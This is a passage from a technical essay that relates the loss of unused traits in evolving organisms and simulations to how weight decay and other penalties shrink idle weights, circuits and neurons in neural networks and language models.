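For most other foods, later work overturned Cooper's conclusion. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the dye test and found that respiration on glucose had fallen, although the populations were about 70% fitter on glucose than their ancestor. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the dye showed respiration even though the bacteria didn't grow. So Leiby and Marx measured growth rates directly, in shaken cultures, mainly on foods where the dye test had shown widespread losses. The table gives the number of combinations of strain and food in which growth was better or worse than the ancestor's.

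| Generation | Mutation rate | Better growth | Worse growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | normal | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | high | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | normal | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | high | 39 | 115 |

Strains with a normal mutation rate still grew better than their ancestor on most of these foods after 50,000 generations without them. Some of the gains may be side effects of adapting to glucose or to life in the flasks. Others may have evolved because the cells were using the food, since they release compounds such as acetate, and growth on acetate improved in almost all strains. The heavy losses were in strains with a high mutation rate, five of which had declined on nearly every alternative food. Leiby and Marx concluded that neutral mutation was the main cause of these losses.

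This is the better-supported account, since growth is much closer to what selection acts on than the colour of a dye. It also fits Cooper's estimate that a population with a normal mutation rate should acquire about 25 mutations by chance in 10,000 generations, only about one of which should affect food use in a way the plates could detect. Neutral decay should therefore have had little effect on the normal populations, and the growth measurements showed little. Leiby and Marx concede that side effects explain some losses, including ribose, and that proving the cause of any one loss would mean testing its mutations individually.

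They also tested whether cooling could restore lost growth. At 37°C, the temperature of the experiment, the high-mutation strains at generation 50,000 had completely lost the ability to grow in 61 combinations of strain and food. At 30°C, growth returned in 35 of them, compared with 6 of 23 in the strains with normal mutation rates. Cooling can help an unstable protein keep its shape, but it can't repair a gene. Where growth returned, the genes were probably still present and producing proteins, but with enough substitutions to make those proteins unstable at 37°C. The ribose genes, by contrast, had been deleted more than 40,000 generations earlier, so cooling could not restore them.

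## Simulated gene networks that pay for their connections

In a simulation, researchers can remove the upkeep cost of a trait or change its form while keeping everything else the same. They can't do this with a real cavefish and rerun its evolution to see whether its eyes still disappear. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) used simulated gene networks to test the effects of such costs in *How evolution learns to generalise*. They gave the cost of a link between two genes the same mathematical form as a penalty on a weight, and compared an L1 cost, an L2 cost and no cost. The idea builds on research, reviewed by Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, arguing that natural selection changes the links between genes in much the same way as learning changes the weights of a neural network.

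### The model

Each simulated embryo starts with a list of numbers, one per trait. A matrix holds the strength of every link between genes, and the genes act on one another through these links until the embryo becomes an adult. Kouvaris and colleagues draw the adult as an insect with four body parts, including antennae and front wings, each either present or absent. Four traits encode each part. Front wings are present when their four values are + + − − and absent when they are − − + +.

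Each environment favours one combination of parts. The whole class has eight combinations, counting a body and its exact opposite as one. The networks evolved in only three of the eight environments. These three alternated every 20,000 generations for 9 million generations.

Fitness is a benefit minus a cost:

fitness = ½(1 + P·S/N) − λc

Here P is the adult pattern, S is the pattern that the environment favours, and N is the number of traits. P·S is the sum of the trait-by-trait products of the two patterns. A perfect match gives a benefit of 1, and a body with 14 of 16 traits right gives 0.875. The cost c is the average of |w| (L1) or w² (L2) over all N² possible links, where w is a link's strength, and λ sets how heavily the cost counts. Kouvaris and colleagues liken this cost to that of making regulatory proteins in *E. coli*.

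Small random mutations change the links, and a mutant network replaces the current one only if its fitness is higher. This is a stricter version of the process that Whitelam and colleagues related to gradient descent, because harmful mutations never survive.

Kouvaris and colleagues tested what a network had learned by holding its links fixed, growing 5,000 adults from random starting values and counting how often each body appeared. The training error is the mismatch between these counts and the three past environments, and the test error is the mismatch between the counts and the whole class.

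### What each cost did

Without a penalty on connections, training and test error both fell at first. Then test error rose while training error kept falling, because the networks increasingly produced the three bodies from their past and neglected the others in the class. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting. No rate of switching between environments led the networks to produce the whole class.

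An L2 cost with λ = 38 stopped the test error from rising again and kept it close to the level that stopping evolution at the best moment would have given. Networks with this cost produced unfamiliar bodies more often than networks without a cost, but one body in the class never appeared.

With an L1 cost at λ = 0.22, the test error fell to zero and the networks produced every body in the class, including the one that the L2 networks could not produce. They also adapted faster. When Kouvaris and colleagues froze the links and let only the starting values evolve, the L1 networks could reach all the targets, while the others still failed to produce the missing body.

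The difference comes from which links survive. Links within a body part reflect patterns that hold in every environment, such as + + going with − −. Links between parts reflect coincidences, such as front wings and antennae occurring together in two of the three past environments. These coincidences are weaker, so the links that reflect them bring less benefit. The L1 penalty removed these links, leaving the four parts free to vary independently.

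The L1 penalty removed the networks' bias toward previously encountered combinations of parts but kept the parts themselves, so the networks could still produce all the old bodies.

### Why L1 removes links and L2 weakens them

Under L1, a strong link adds more to the penalty than a weak one, so the common description of L1 as an equal charge on every link is slightly misleading. Weakening a link by 0.01 lowers the L1 penalty by the same amount whether its strength falls from 0.10 to 0.09 or from 0.01 to zero. Under L2, the first of these reductions lowers the penalty 19 times as much as the second.

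The difference between the L1 and L2 penalties matters most for links that are only slightly useful. Suppose that strengthening a link raises the benefit by 0.15/N² per unit of strength. At λ = 0.22, the L1 penalty rises by 0.22/N² per unit at any strength, so weakening the link gives a net gain until its strength reaches zero. At λ = 38, the L2 penalty rises by 76w/N² per unit, where w is the link's strength. This rate shrinks as the link weakens and equals the benefit's rate at a strength of about 0.002, where the link stays.

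The same calculations show that the two costs pull a link of strength 0.003 toward zero equally hard, and that the L2 cost pulls harder on any stronger link. The L1 cost therefore didn't succeed by being harsher overall.

For a link with no benefit, both penalties favour zero. In the model, any improvement in fitness spreads, however small. But in a real population, the L2 penalty on a very weak link would be too small for selection to act on, so an unused link could persist at low strength. Kouvaris and colleagues suggest that real penalties could depend on the number of regulatory proteins or on the strength of their influence, and it isn't clear which form is closer to biology.

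The size of the penalty also matters. At λ = 0.4, less than twice the value that worked so well, the L1 networks learned nothing because the penalty outweighed the benefit of even the useful links. The bodies in this model also consist of independent parts, the case where machine learning theory predicts that L1 will do better than L2. If real body parts depend on one another, an L1 penalty could remove links that matter.

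Kouvaris and colleagues measured how well networks generalize to new environments. No trait in their study became permanently useless, because all three past environments kept returning. But one result from the runs without a connection cost suggests that an early adaptation can persist for millions of generations after selection turns against it. When each environment lasted 4 million generations, the networks settled on the body that the first one favoured and never evolved the others, although the other two environments took up two thirds of the run. A cost might have made the early adaptation easier to lose, but they tested costs only with faster switching.

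### Costs that produce separate modules

Other simulations penalise connections in small neural networks and test the effect of changing the task. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), networks with an eight-pixel retina evolved for 25,000 generations to detect whether objects were present on both the left and right sides. Selection favoured only accuracy in one treatment, but also favoured less wiring in the other, measured by the squared length of the connections. Wiring affected only about a quarter of the selection decisions in that second treatment.

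Clune and colleagues then transferred networks that had reached perfect accuracy to a new task, reporting whether there was an object on either side. They also ran the experiment in the opposite order with new networks.

| Median result, unless stated | Accuracy only | Accuracy and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
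| Generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

A module here is a cluster of neurons with many connections among themselves and few to the rest of the network. Most networks that evolved under the connection penalty had one module for each side of the retina, so a change of task required only a new way of combining the two modules' outputs. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) found in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* that penalizing connections also leads to modules nested inside larger modules.

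The networks switched quickly to their second task, but Clune and colleagues didn't test relearning by returning them to the first, so nobody knows how much of the first skill was left after the second replaced it.

They ran a check that bears on neutral decay. With no penalty on connections, they made mutations that remove connections ten times as likely as mutations that add them. The networks kept as many connections as before and became no more modular. A strong mutational bias towards loss was therefore not enough to prune these networks, whereas selection for less wiring did prune them. Many of the connections were probably useful, so removing any one of them would have reduced accuracy, even if a simpler network could have managed without them.

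### Keeping a skill through the off season

Neural networks often lose an old skill quickly when they learn a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* attributes this partly to networks spreading each skill across many connections, so that changes for the new skill damage the old one. A connection cost might reduce this damage if it separates skills into modules.

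Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tested this in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), using simulated animals that had to learn which foods were poisonous. Each animal lived through three summers and three winters, each lasting five days. Summer and winter each had four foods, two of them poisonous. The poisonous foods were different in every lifetime, so the animals couldn't inherit the answers. An animal that remembered the summer foods through the winter didn't have to try the poisonous ones again the next summer.

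Evolution set the wiring, and learning adjusted the strength of the connections during each life. After 20,000 generations, networks that evolved with a penalty on the number of connections had a median of 35.5 connections, compared with 82 for networks that evolved without it. On the food task, where a perfect score is 1 and eating everything scores 0.5, the networks with the penalty scored 0.94 and those without it scored 0.78. The networks with the penalty also learned more and forgot a smaller percentage of what they had learned.

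To check that better memory explained the higher scores, Ellefsen and colleagues repeated the experiment but scrambled the learned connections at every change of season. Both groups now scored 0.91. This was an improvement for the networks without a connection cost, which suggests that what they retained from one season had been interfering with the next.

The learning rule helps explain why modules might protect a skill. A connection changes only if the neurons at both ends are active and "modulatory" neurons turn learning on there. In winter, the summer inputs are silent, so the connections leading directly from them don't change. The damage happens further in, where both seasons use the same neurons, so sharing fewer neurons should reduce it. When Ellefsen and colleagues removed the modulatory neurons, both groups did badly (0.72 with the connection cost and 0.70 without), so the cost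 helps little unless the network can also control where it learns. They concede that having fewer connections may reduce forgetting even without modularity.

This is good evidence that penalizing connections can protect an old skill, but we shouldn't expect the same from weight decay. The penalty here applied to inherited wiring and acted through selection between generations. Nothing pulled learned connections towards zero within a lifetime, so the ones behind a summer skill didn't shrink during the winter. A penalty applied during training might encourage separate modules while the network still needs both skills, then shrink the weights of whichever module goes idle. The animals also evolved in a world where summer always returned, so selection favoured those that remembered their summer skills.

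Changing seasons can also make networks smaller. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke evolved networks for simulated foragers that lived through one to four seasons, each with its own colours of edible and poisonous food. In half the experiments, the energy a forager used at each step grew in proportion to the size of its network. Doubling the starting size increased the energy used over a 100-step trial by about as much as one item of food provided.

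With this penalty, the networks evolved to be smaller in all four environments, with no significant loss of performance. Without the penalty, the number of seasons made no difference to network size. With it, networks in the four-season environment ended up smaller than those in the one- and two-season environments. Heesom-Green and colleagues explain that foragers in changeable environments found less food and so couldn't support large networks. That explanation fits animals better than it fits the simulation, in which foragers couldn't starve and the penalty was subtracted from their score. It seems more likely that extra neurons improved foraging less in the four-season environment, so the improvement outweighed the penalty less often.

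### Signals and functions that lose their use

Experiments with Avida come closer to testing what happens to a trait that is no longer useful. In this program, small pieces of self-copying code mutate and compete for processor time. Weigel, Testa and colleagues (2015), in *Context matters*, gave these digital organisms an instruction for sending a mating signal, which used processor time whenever it ran. They then varied how strongly the organisms preferred mates that signalled, from 100% to zero, and followed the populations for about 700 generations.

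When organisms could also mate without signalling, the signal declined substantially only when the preference was zero. A preference of 25% was enough to maintain it. Populations lost the signal either almost immediately or not at all, so a small remaining benefit determined whether they kept it.

Weigel and colleagues describe the signal as selectively neutral once the preference was gone, but it still used processor time, so selection may have helped to remove it. Losses were less predictable in small populations, which suggests that chance also played a part. Because they never varied how much processor time the signal used, the experiment can't separate selection from chance. They also didn't restore the preference to see how quickly signalling returned.

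Some functions persist without any reward of their own. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes Avida populations whose ancestors could perform several logic operations. When the experimenters rewarded only the operation EQU, the populations lost most of the others. But the descendants of two ancestors always kept the operation OR, and often became better at it as they became better at EQU. As with the silent crickets' singing movements, the two operations probably share some of their machinery. A penalty on unused code would have little effect on OR in these organisms, because the code that performs it is also used for EQU, which is still rewarded.

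## How fast penalties shrink a weight that nothing uses

In the simulated gene networks, a connection cost affected only which networks survived. In ordinary training, a penalty changes each weight directly at every step, so simple arithmetic shows how an unused weight shrinks over time.

Suppose a weight starts at w₀ and its loss gradient is exactly zero from then on. This is an idealisation, but some forgetting comes close to it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) analyses a simplified network that learns one task and then another. If the two tasks use entirely separate internal features, the second task's gradient doesn't change the first task's features, but weight decay still weakens them.

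### Four rules for one idle weight

Let η be the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. Decoupled weight decay multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, so after t steps

w_t = w₀(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ w₀e^(−ηλt).

The weight halves every 0.693/(ηλ) steps, whatever its starting size. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the half-life is about 23,100 steps.

An L2 penalty of (λ/2)w² has the gradient λw. Plain gradient descent subtracts η times this gradient, which leaves (1 − ηλ)w, so an unused weight shrinks along the same path as under weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that the two rules match for plain gradient descent in general, once λ is rescaled by the learning rate where necessary.

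An L1 penalty of λ|w| pulls the weight toward zero with constant force. Plain gradient descent removes ηλ at each step, so the weight reaches zero in w₀/(ηλ) steps. It then moves back and forth across zero unless the program stops it there. Because λ has a different meaning under L1, a fair comparison gives both penalties the same pull at the start. With the numbers above, L1 brings the weight to zero in 33,300 steps, while decoupled decay leaves 37% of it after the same number of steps.

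L2 behaves very differently inside Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the typical recent size of that gradient, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. As Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, explain, this makes the steps about as large as η whatever the scale of the gradient. For an idle weight, the L2 penalty supplies the whole gradient, so

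step ≈ η · λw/(λw + ε).

The weight therefore loses about η per step until λw gets close to ε. With λ = 0.1 and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, that happens only at a weight of 10⁻⁷, far smaller than a single step. At η = 0.0003, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in 67 steps if every step were that size. The later steps are shorter because Adam's running averages lag behind the shrinking gradient, but about 80% of the weight is gone after 70 steps. Decoupled decay removes 0.2% in the same number of steps.

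A weight that was recently in use shrinks slowly at first, because Adam's divisor still reflects its old loss gradients. If these were 100 times as large as the penalty's gradient, the weight of 0.02 takes about 2,400 steps to halve with Adam's original default, which averages over about 1,000 steps. With the 20-step average common in language models, it takes around 200.

Loshchilov and Hutter considered it a defect that L2 regularization inside Adam barely restrains weights with large gradients. In the comparison with the energy needed to maintain a trait, this means the penalty hardly affects a circuit that is in use and quickly shrinks one that falls out of use. Decoupled weight decay shrinks both by the same fraction, and the circuit in use survives because the loss gradient rebuilds it.

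### Half-lives in real training runs

Language models mostly use decoupled decay, and *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ. The effect of a given λ depends on the implementation. In the common software libraries, each step removes a fraction ηλ of the weight, but in Loshchilov and Hutter's original version it removes a fraction λ. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.0003, each step removes 0.003% of the weight in the libraries and 10% in the original version.

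When the learning rate changes during training, an unused weight shrinks to w₀e^(−λΣη), where Ση is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, the exponent is half what it would be if the rate stayed at its peak for the same number of steps.

Two technical reports give enough detail to apply the formula. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger and a smaller model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A circuit has to form before it can fall idle, so the last column assumes it was idle for the second half of the main training run.

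| Model | Peak η | λ | Half-life in steps | Total steps | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 7 billion weights | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 38,500 | 1,100,000 | 0.005% |
| K2-Horizon, 32 billion | 0.00015 | 0.06 | 77,000 | 1,100,000 | 0.7% |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion | 0.00014 | 0.073 | 67,800 | 450,000 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.00027 | 0.1 | 25,700 | about 424,000 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 34,700 | about 350,000 | 3% |

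The DeepSeek rows are rougher because the step counts are the amount of training text divided by the largest batch size, and the calculation leaves out the fall in learning rate near the end. DeepSeek also trained most of the weights with another optimizer, Muon, so these rows depend on the assumption that Muon's decay takes the same form.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared values of λ from 0 to 1 in a model with a billion weights, and 0.6 gave the lowest loss on unseen text. At a learning rate of 0.0003, decay this strong would cut the half-life of an unused weight to about 3,900 steps.

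Decay shrinks an unused weight very little in the shorter training that follows. A fine-tune of 1,000 steps with η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.01 shrinks it by 0.01%. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a similar fine-tune, with 1,024 steps and the same λ and peak learning rate. Its learning rate rose and then fell, so the shrinkage was nearer 0.005%.

Some fine-tuning uses no decay. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retraced the later training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion weights. The decay was zero while the model learned from example answers and from preferences between answers. In the reinforcement learning that followed, λ was 0.01 and η was 0.0000005, so each step should have removed five billionths of an idle weight. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds away relative changes smaller than about 30 billionths, so the weight probably didn't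 change.

Weight decay can remove nearly all the strength of a circuit that stops being useful early in the main training run. If the circuit stops being useful only during fine-tuning, decay barely changes it, and any substantial damage has to come from the gradient.

### Circuits that multiply weights

A signal usually passes through several layers, so a circuit's strength depends on a product of weights. In the simplest case, with one weight in each of two layers, the strength is s = ab. Each step, decay multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ, so it multiplies s by (1 − ηλ)². The circuit therefore fades about twice as fast as a single weight, with a half-life of 11,550 steps instead of 23,100.

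It also regrows differently. Suppose that training rewards the circuit again, and that the loss falls by G for each unit of s. Under plain gradient descent, a grows by ηGb per step and b grows by ηGa, so each weight's growth depends on the size of the other. If the two are equal, then while the circuit is small

s_t ≈ s₀e^(2η(G − λ)t).

If G is less than λ, the circuit keeps shrinking even though it has become useful. Otherwise it grows exponentially, and recovery takes a time proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which it had shrunk. With η = 0.01, G = 1 and a negligible λ, a circuit recovers in about 230 steps from 1% of its old strength and in about 460 steps from 0.01%.

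A single weight regrows by the same ηG at every step, so a remnant of 1% saves only 1% of the regrowth time. In a two-layer circuit, even a tiny remnant can save much more, because the circuit would never start growing from exactly zero. But a never-trained baseline starts with small random weights, so under plain gradient descent the old circuit's head start should disappear roughly when its remnant is no larger than what random starting weights would supply by chance.

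Adam's steps are close to η even when the gradient is tiny, so two weights that used to be 0.02 could return to that value in about 70 steps, whether they had shrunk to 1% or 0.01% of it. Their remaining size matters less than whether they still have the right signs.

### Shrinking first, overwriting later

In a linear network, shrinking every weight by the same fraction preserves the pattern the network has learned. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) proves a version of this for networks of ReLUs, a common type of neuron, without the constant offsets called biases. Halving all the weights in such a network halves its output scores once per layer, so the scores of a three-layer network fall to one eighth. The network becomes less confident, but its highest-scoring answer stays the same.

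As a circuit fades inside a working network, the circuits around it keep their size and outweigh its effect on the output. The network can then stop showing the ability even though the circuit's pattern of weights remains intact. The pattern can survive at such small sizes because floating-point numbers record a weight of 0.00002 about as precisely as one of 0.02.

Noise is what destroys the pattern. Idle weights often share a network with busy ones and receive small, meaningless gradients, which Adam scales up to steps of about η. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, use a standard random-walk model of this. A weight that receives only noise doesn't shrink to zero under decoupled decay. It settles at a typical size of

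√(η/2λ),

which is 0.039 for η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. A weight that started at 0.02 would end up larger than it began, although almost none of its old value would be left.

The model also shows how decay and noise work together. After 167,000 steps, decay has reduced the original 0.02 to 0.00013, and the noise around it is about 290 times as large. Without decay, the original 0.02 would still be there in full, under noise that had grown to 0.12, only six times as large. Noise alone buries old information slowly, and decay speeds this up a great deal because it shrinks old contributions more than recent ones. Wang and Aitchison describe the same effect from the other side. They show that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates, in which an update's influence falls by 63% every 1/(ηλ) steps. (A circuit spread over many weights can outlast this for a while, since its overall pattern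 may be detectable when no single weight is.)

New learning can overwrite old information much faster than decay shrinks it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted thousands of documents, most of them only once, into the last 23,852 steps of OLMo 2 1B's main training. They compared the result with a run that lacked the documents, tracking how much more probable each document had become to the model. This increase fell to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. With the settings they used, decay would shrink an idle weight by only 8.5% over the entire stage, so nearly all the loss must have come from training on other text.

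The average trace for documents seen once then kept about 89% of its remaining size through more than 16,000 further steps of post-training on a different kind of data. How fast new learning overwrites an old trace evidently depends on what the model is learning as well as the number of steps.

### Weights in front of a normalization layer

Most language models rescale their internal signals at many points. A common method, RMS normalization, divides a list of numbers by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. The lists (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) come out identical. So if all the weights that produce the list shrink by half, the next layer receives the same numbers and the model's behaviour doesn't change. The model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) normalizes both the input and the output of every block, so shrinking all of a block's final weights by the same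 factor should have almost no effect.

Normalization protects a group of weights only if they shrink together. If just the weights that produce the first number halve, (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 4). After normalization, the first number drops from 0.85 to 0.50 and the second rises from 1.13 to 1.32, so the shrinking circuit loses influence and its neighbour gains some.

In OLMo 2, weight decay also shrinks the gains, which are learned numbers that multiply each block's normalized output. Nakatsuka and Kubo report that the gain of the first attention block was 0.58 after 10,000 steps and 0.15 after 40,000, when the formula for an idle weight gives 0.17. By 150,000 steps the formula gives 0.002, but the gain had levelled off at 0.055, near the noise level of 0.045.

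That block was in use all along. Its output lost nine tenths of its scale while the model went on improving, so small weights are poor evidence that an ability has gone. This is partly because a gain's effect depends on its size relative to the other signals. Nakatsuka and Kubo point out that rescaling all the gains and the table of word representations by one common factor should leave the network's function almost unchanged. In practice, though, a factor of two changed the model's loss by 0.1 to 0.5 nats, a noticeable amount. The designers of OLMo 2 had also exempted the table from decay, and it kept growing while the gains shrank.

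Shrinking the weights in front of a normalization layer still makes them easier to change. A step of 0.0003 changes a weight of 0.02 by 1.5%, and a weight of 0.002 by 15%. Decay there may speed the loss of an old ability, even if it does nothing to that ability directly, because new learning can change the direction of the weights more quickly.

### Penalties on activity

Engineers can also penalize activations, the numbers that neurons produce when the network processes an input. Take a neuron whose output is wx when its input x is present and zero otherwise, and add a penalty of μ/2 times the average squared output. If the input is present in a fraction p of the training examples, the penalty's gradient for w is μpx²w. Under plain gradient descent, the weight's half-life is

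0.693/(ημpx²).

If the neuron fires on 1% of examples, its weight shrinks a hundred times more slowly than if it fired on all of them. If it never fires, p is zero and the weight doesn't shrink.

A penalty on activations applies only when a circuit is active, much as a bacterium uses energy on spores only when it forms them. If a circuit responds only to a rare input and that input never occurs in training, the activation penalty has no effect on it. Weight decay still shrinks the circuit's weights, just as an eye uses energy even in the dark.

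Even a useless circuit that fires often may survive an activation penalty in some form. Training can lower the penalty by raising the threshold at which the circuit's first neuron fires. Once that neuron stops firing, the penalty no longer acts on the rest of the circuit, and the later weights stay at full size. The circuit would then be more like the silenced eye genes of cavefish than a deleted gene, and a small change to the threshold could bring the ability back.

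### Decay as deliberate forgetting

Some researchers want networks to forget, because a network that learns continually from a changing world has to make room for new information. In *Learning to Forget*, Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) argue that weight decay can make a network forget, but that a single rate doesn't suit every weight. Their method, FADE, gives each weight its own decay rate and adjusts it according to whether more or less forgetting would have reduced the latest error.

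In a simple test, the network had to track a signal that depended on 5 of its 20 inputs, in a way that kept changing. FADE settled on a λ, here the fraction of a weight removed at each step, of about 0.02 for the weights of the relevant inputs and about 0.9 for the others. The useful weights had a half-life of about 34 steps, while the useless ones lost about 90% of their value at every step.

Ramesh and colleagues ran a harder test on images of handwritten characters in 47 classes, reshuffling the labels every 2,500 steps. They also ran a version in which 24 of the classes kept their labels. The table shows average accuracy for plain gradient descent. The first three rows are for a fixed decay rate, and the last two are for decay applied only to the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into labels.

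| Decay | All labels reshuffled | 24 classes keep their labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| Same rate for every weight | 34% | 69% |
| Final layer only | 80% | 83% |
| Final layer only, rates set by FADE | 81% | 85% |

Decaying every weight helped a little when all the old labels were useless, but hurt when half of them were still correct. Most of the improvement came from restricting decay to the final layer, where the outdated labels were. FADE's individual rates added only one or two points over the best fixed rate. When all the old labels were useless, the best fixed λ was about 0.001, which shrinks an unsupported weight to 8% of its size between reshuffles.

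Each reshuffle was random, so the old labels never returned. The accuracies show that decay helped the network learn new labels, but the network may still have been able to relearn the old ones faster than one that had never been trained.

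## Neurons that fall out of use in small networks

Few weights lose their gradient completely. More often, a neuron still contributes a little to the network's answers, and whether it survives weight decay depends on how that contribution compares with the penalty. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) measured this balance in networks small enough to examine neuron by neuron.

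The networks learned addition modulo 31, in which totals wrap around at 31, so 20 + 15 gives 4. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Sager and colleagues trained the networks on 60% of the 961 possible pairs of numbers and tested them on the rest. They used the Adam optimizer with an L2 penalty (λ = 0.001). The networks fitted their training pairs within 100 epochs, or passes through those pairs, but took 1,250 to 1,500 epochs to reach 95% accuracy on the others. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking. By the end, the networks represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles.

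To estimate how many first-layer neurons took part, Sager and colleagues measured the overall size, a, of the weights leading out of each neuron and calculated

effective number = (Σa)² / Σa².

This gives 256 if all the neurons have outgoing weights of equal size, and 1 if only one neuron has any. The effective number was about 255 when the networks had just fitted their training pairs, and 154 at the end of training. At that point, about 84 of the 256 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average size. Dividing the effective number by 256 gives a participation of 0.60. Participation had fallen almost to this level by the time accuracy jumped, and it was still 0.60 after 200,000 epochs.

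Sager and colleagues deleted a layer's neurons in order, starting with those whose outgoing weights were smallest. Accuracy stayed above 90% until 62% of the layer was gone, so most of those neurons were doing little. The small outgoing weights alone could not have shown this, because larger incoming weights can make up for them.

### Learning signal against penalty

A neuron's learning signal is the size of the loss gradient for its incoming weights. According to Sager and colleagues, a neuron stays in use when this signal is large relative to the part of its update that doesn't come from the gradient, which in these networks is the L2 penalty.

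An idealised weight w shows why the ratio matters. Suppose the loss gradient pulls the weight upward with constant strength G while the penalty pulls it down with strength λw. Adam moves the weight in the direction of the stronger pull, so it settles where the two are equal, at w = G/λ. With λ = 0.001, a gradient of 0.0001 holds the weight at 0.1, and a gradient a tenth as strong holds it at 0.01. AdamW rescales the gradient before applying the decay, so G cancels out and both gradients would hold the weight at the same size.

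Weak neurons also tend to get weak signals, because a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights multiply each other. Sager and colleagues analysed this in a simplified linear network without a penalty, where each neuron's contribution grows in proportion to its current size. If two neurons start with contributions of 0.01 and 0.04 that must grow to a total of 1, they end at 0.2 and 0.8, compared with about 0.43 and 0.57 if both get equally strong signals.

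Sager and colleagues then equalized the signals in the real networks by rescaling each first-layer neuron's gradient to the layer's average size at every step, without changing its direction. The effective number rose from 154 to 254, and no neuron was nearly unused. The networks still added angles, though accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

Equal signals might spread the work across neurons regardless of the penalty. To rule this out, Sager and colleagues also rescaled the penalty on each neuron, either alone or together with the signal.

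| Learning signal | Penalty | Participation | Nearly unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.61 | 84 |
| Equalized | Unchanged | 0.99 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Rescaled to give the same ratios as equalizing | 0.99 | 0 |
| Equalized | Rescaled to keep the original ratios | 0.57 | 92 |

In the last row, every neuron gets an equally strong signal, but the ratio of signal to penalty is the same as in ordinary training, and the neurons fall idle as before. Changing only the penalty has the same effect as equalizing the signals. This is strong evidence that the ratio determines whether neurons fall idle. A neuron's signal also has to stay weak for the neuron to fall idle. When Sager and colleagues shuffled the signal strengths among the neurons at every step, participation was 0.99.

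The condition resembles the balance between a trait's benefit and the energy needed to maintain it. A neuron can disappear even if it is still useful, just as selection can remove an organ that helps slightly but takes more energy than its benefit justifies.

The penalty leaves many more neurons nearly unused when it also applies to an extra multiplier on each neuron. Sager and colleagues gave every first-layer neuron a trainable gain, a number that multiplies its input, and penalized the gains as well. About 231 of the 256 neurons ended up nearly unused. This happens partly because, if two multipliers u and v have the product p, the smallest possible value of u² + v² is 2|p|. An L2 penalty on the multipliers therefore acts much like an L1 penalty on their product, so it can remove a weak contribution completely.

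### Idle neurons in language models

Sager and colleagues tested the same condition in a language model with 30 million weights, trained for 24,000 steps on simple children's stories. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, 24% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers (the layers that process each position in the text separately) ended up nearly unused. In the first two of the model's six blocks, about half did. Balancing each neuron's penalty against its signal reduced the overall share to 1.3% and slightly improved the model's predictions, so the unused neurons were not simply surplus.

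Under AdamW, only 0.9% of neurons were nearly unused, and the predictions were even better. Language models mostly use decoupled decay, as in AdamW, so an L2 penalty inside Adam can't be causing many of their neurons to fall out of use.

Neurons can also fall idle for reasons other than a penalty on weights, so a large number of idle neurons isn't enough to show that a penalty removed them. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) looked for dead neurons in two public models trained with Muon. By their criteria, about 1% of the feed-forward neurons in one model, Rnj-1, were dead, most of them in the early layers. In the other, Laguna-XS.2, 28% of those in the first layer were dead. Nearly all of these neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics alike, so they were probably not specialized for a rare kind of input. Dewulf and colleagues trace the problem to the way Muon divides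 its updates. A neuron with persistently small gradients also gets small updates, and stops contributing. They call the evidence from public models preliminary because they could examine the models only after training.

### What became of the idle neurons

Idle neurons can come back into use quickly. Sager and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way for 20,000 epochs, then began equalizing the signals. Participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed above 98%. The reverse change was much slower. When they stopped equalizing the signals in a network that had trained with equalization from the start, participation had fallen only from 0.99 to about 0.7 after 30,000 epochs and was still falling.

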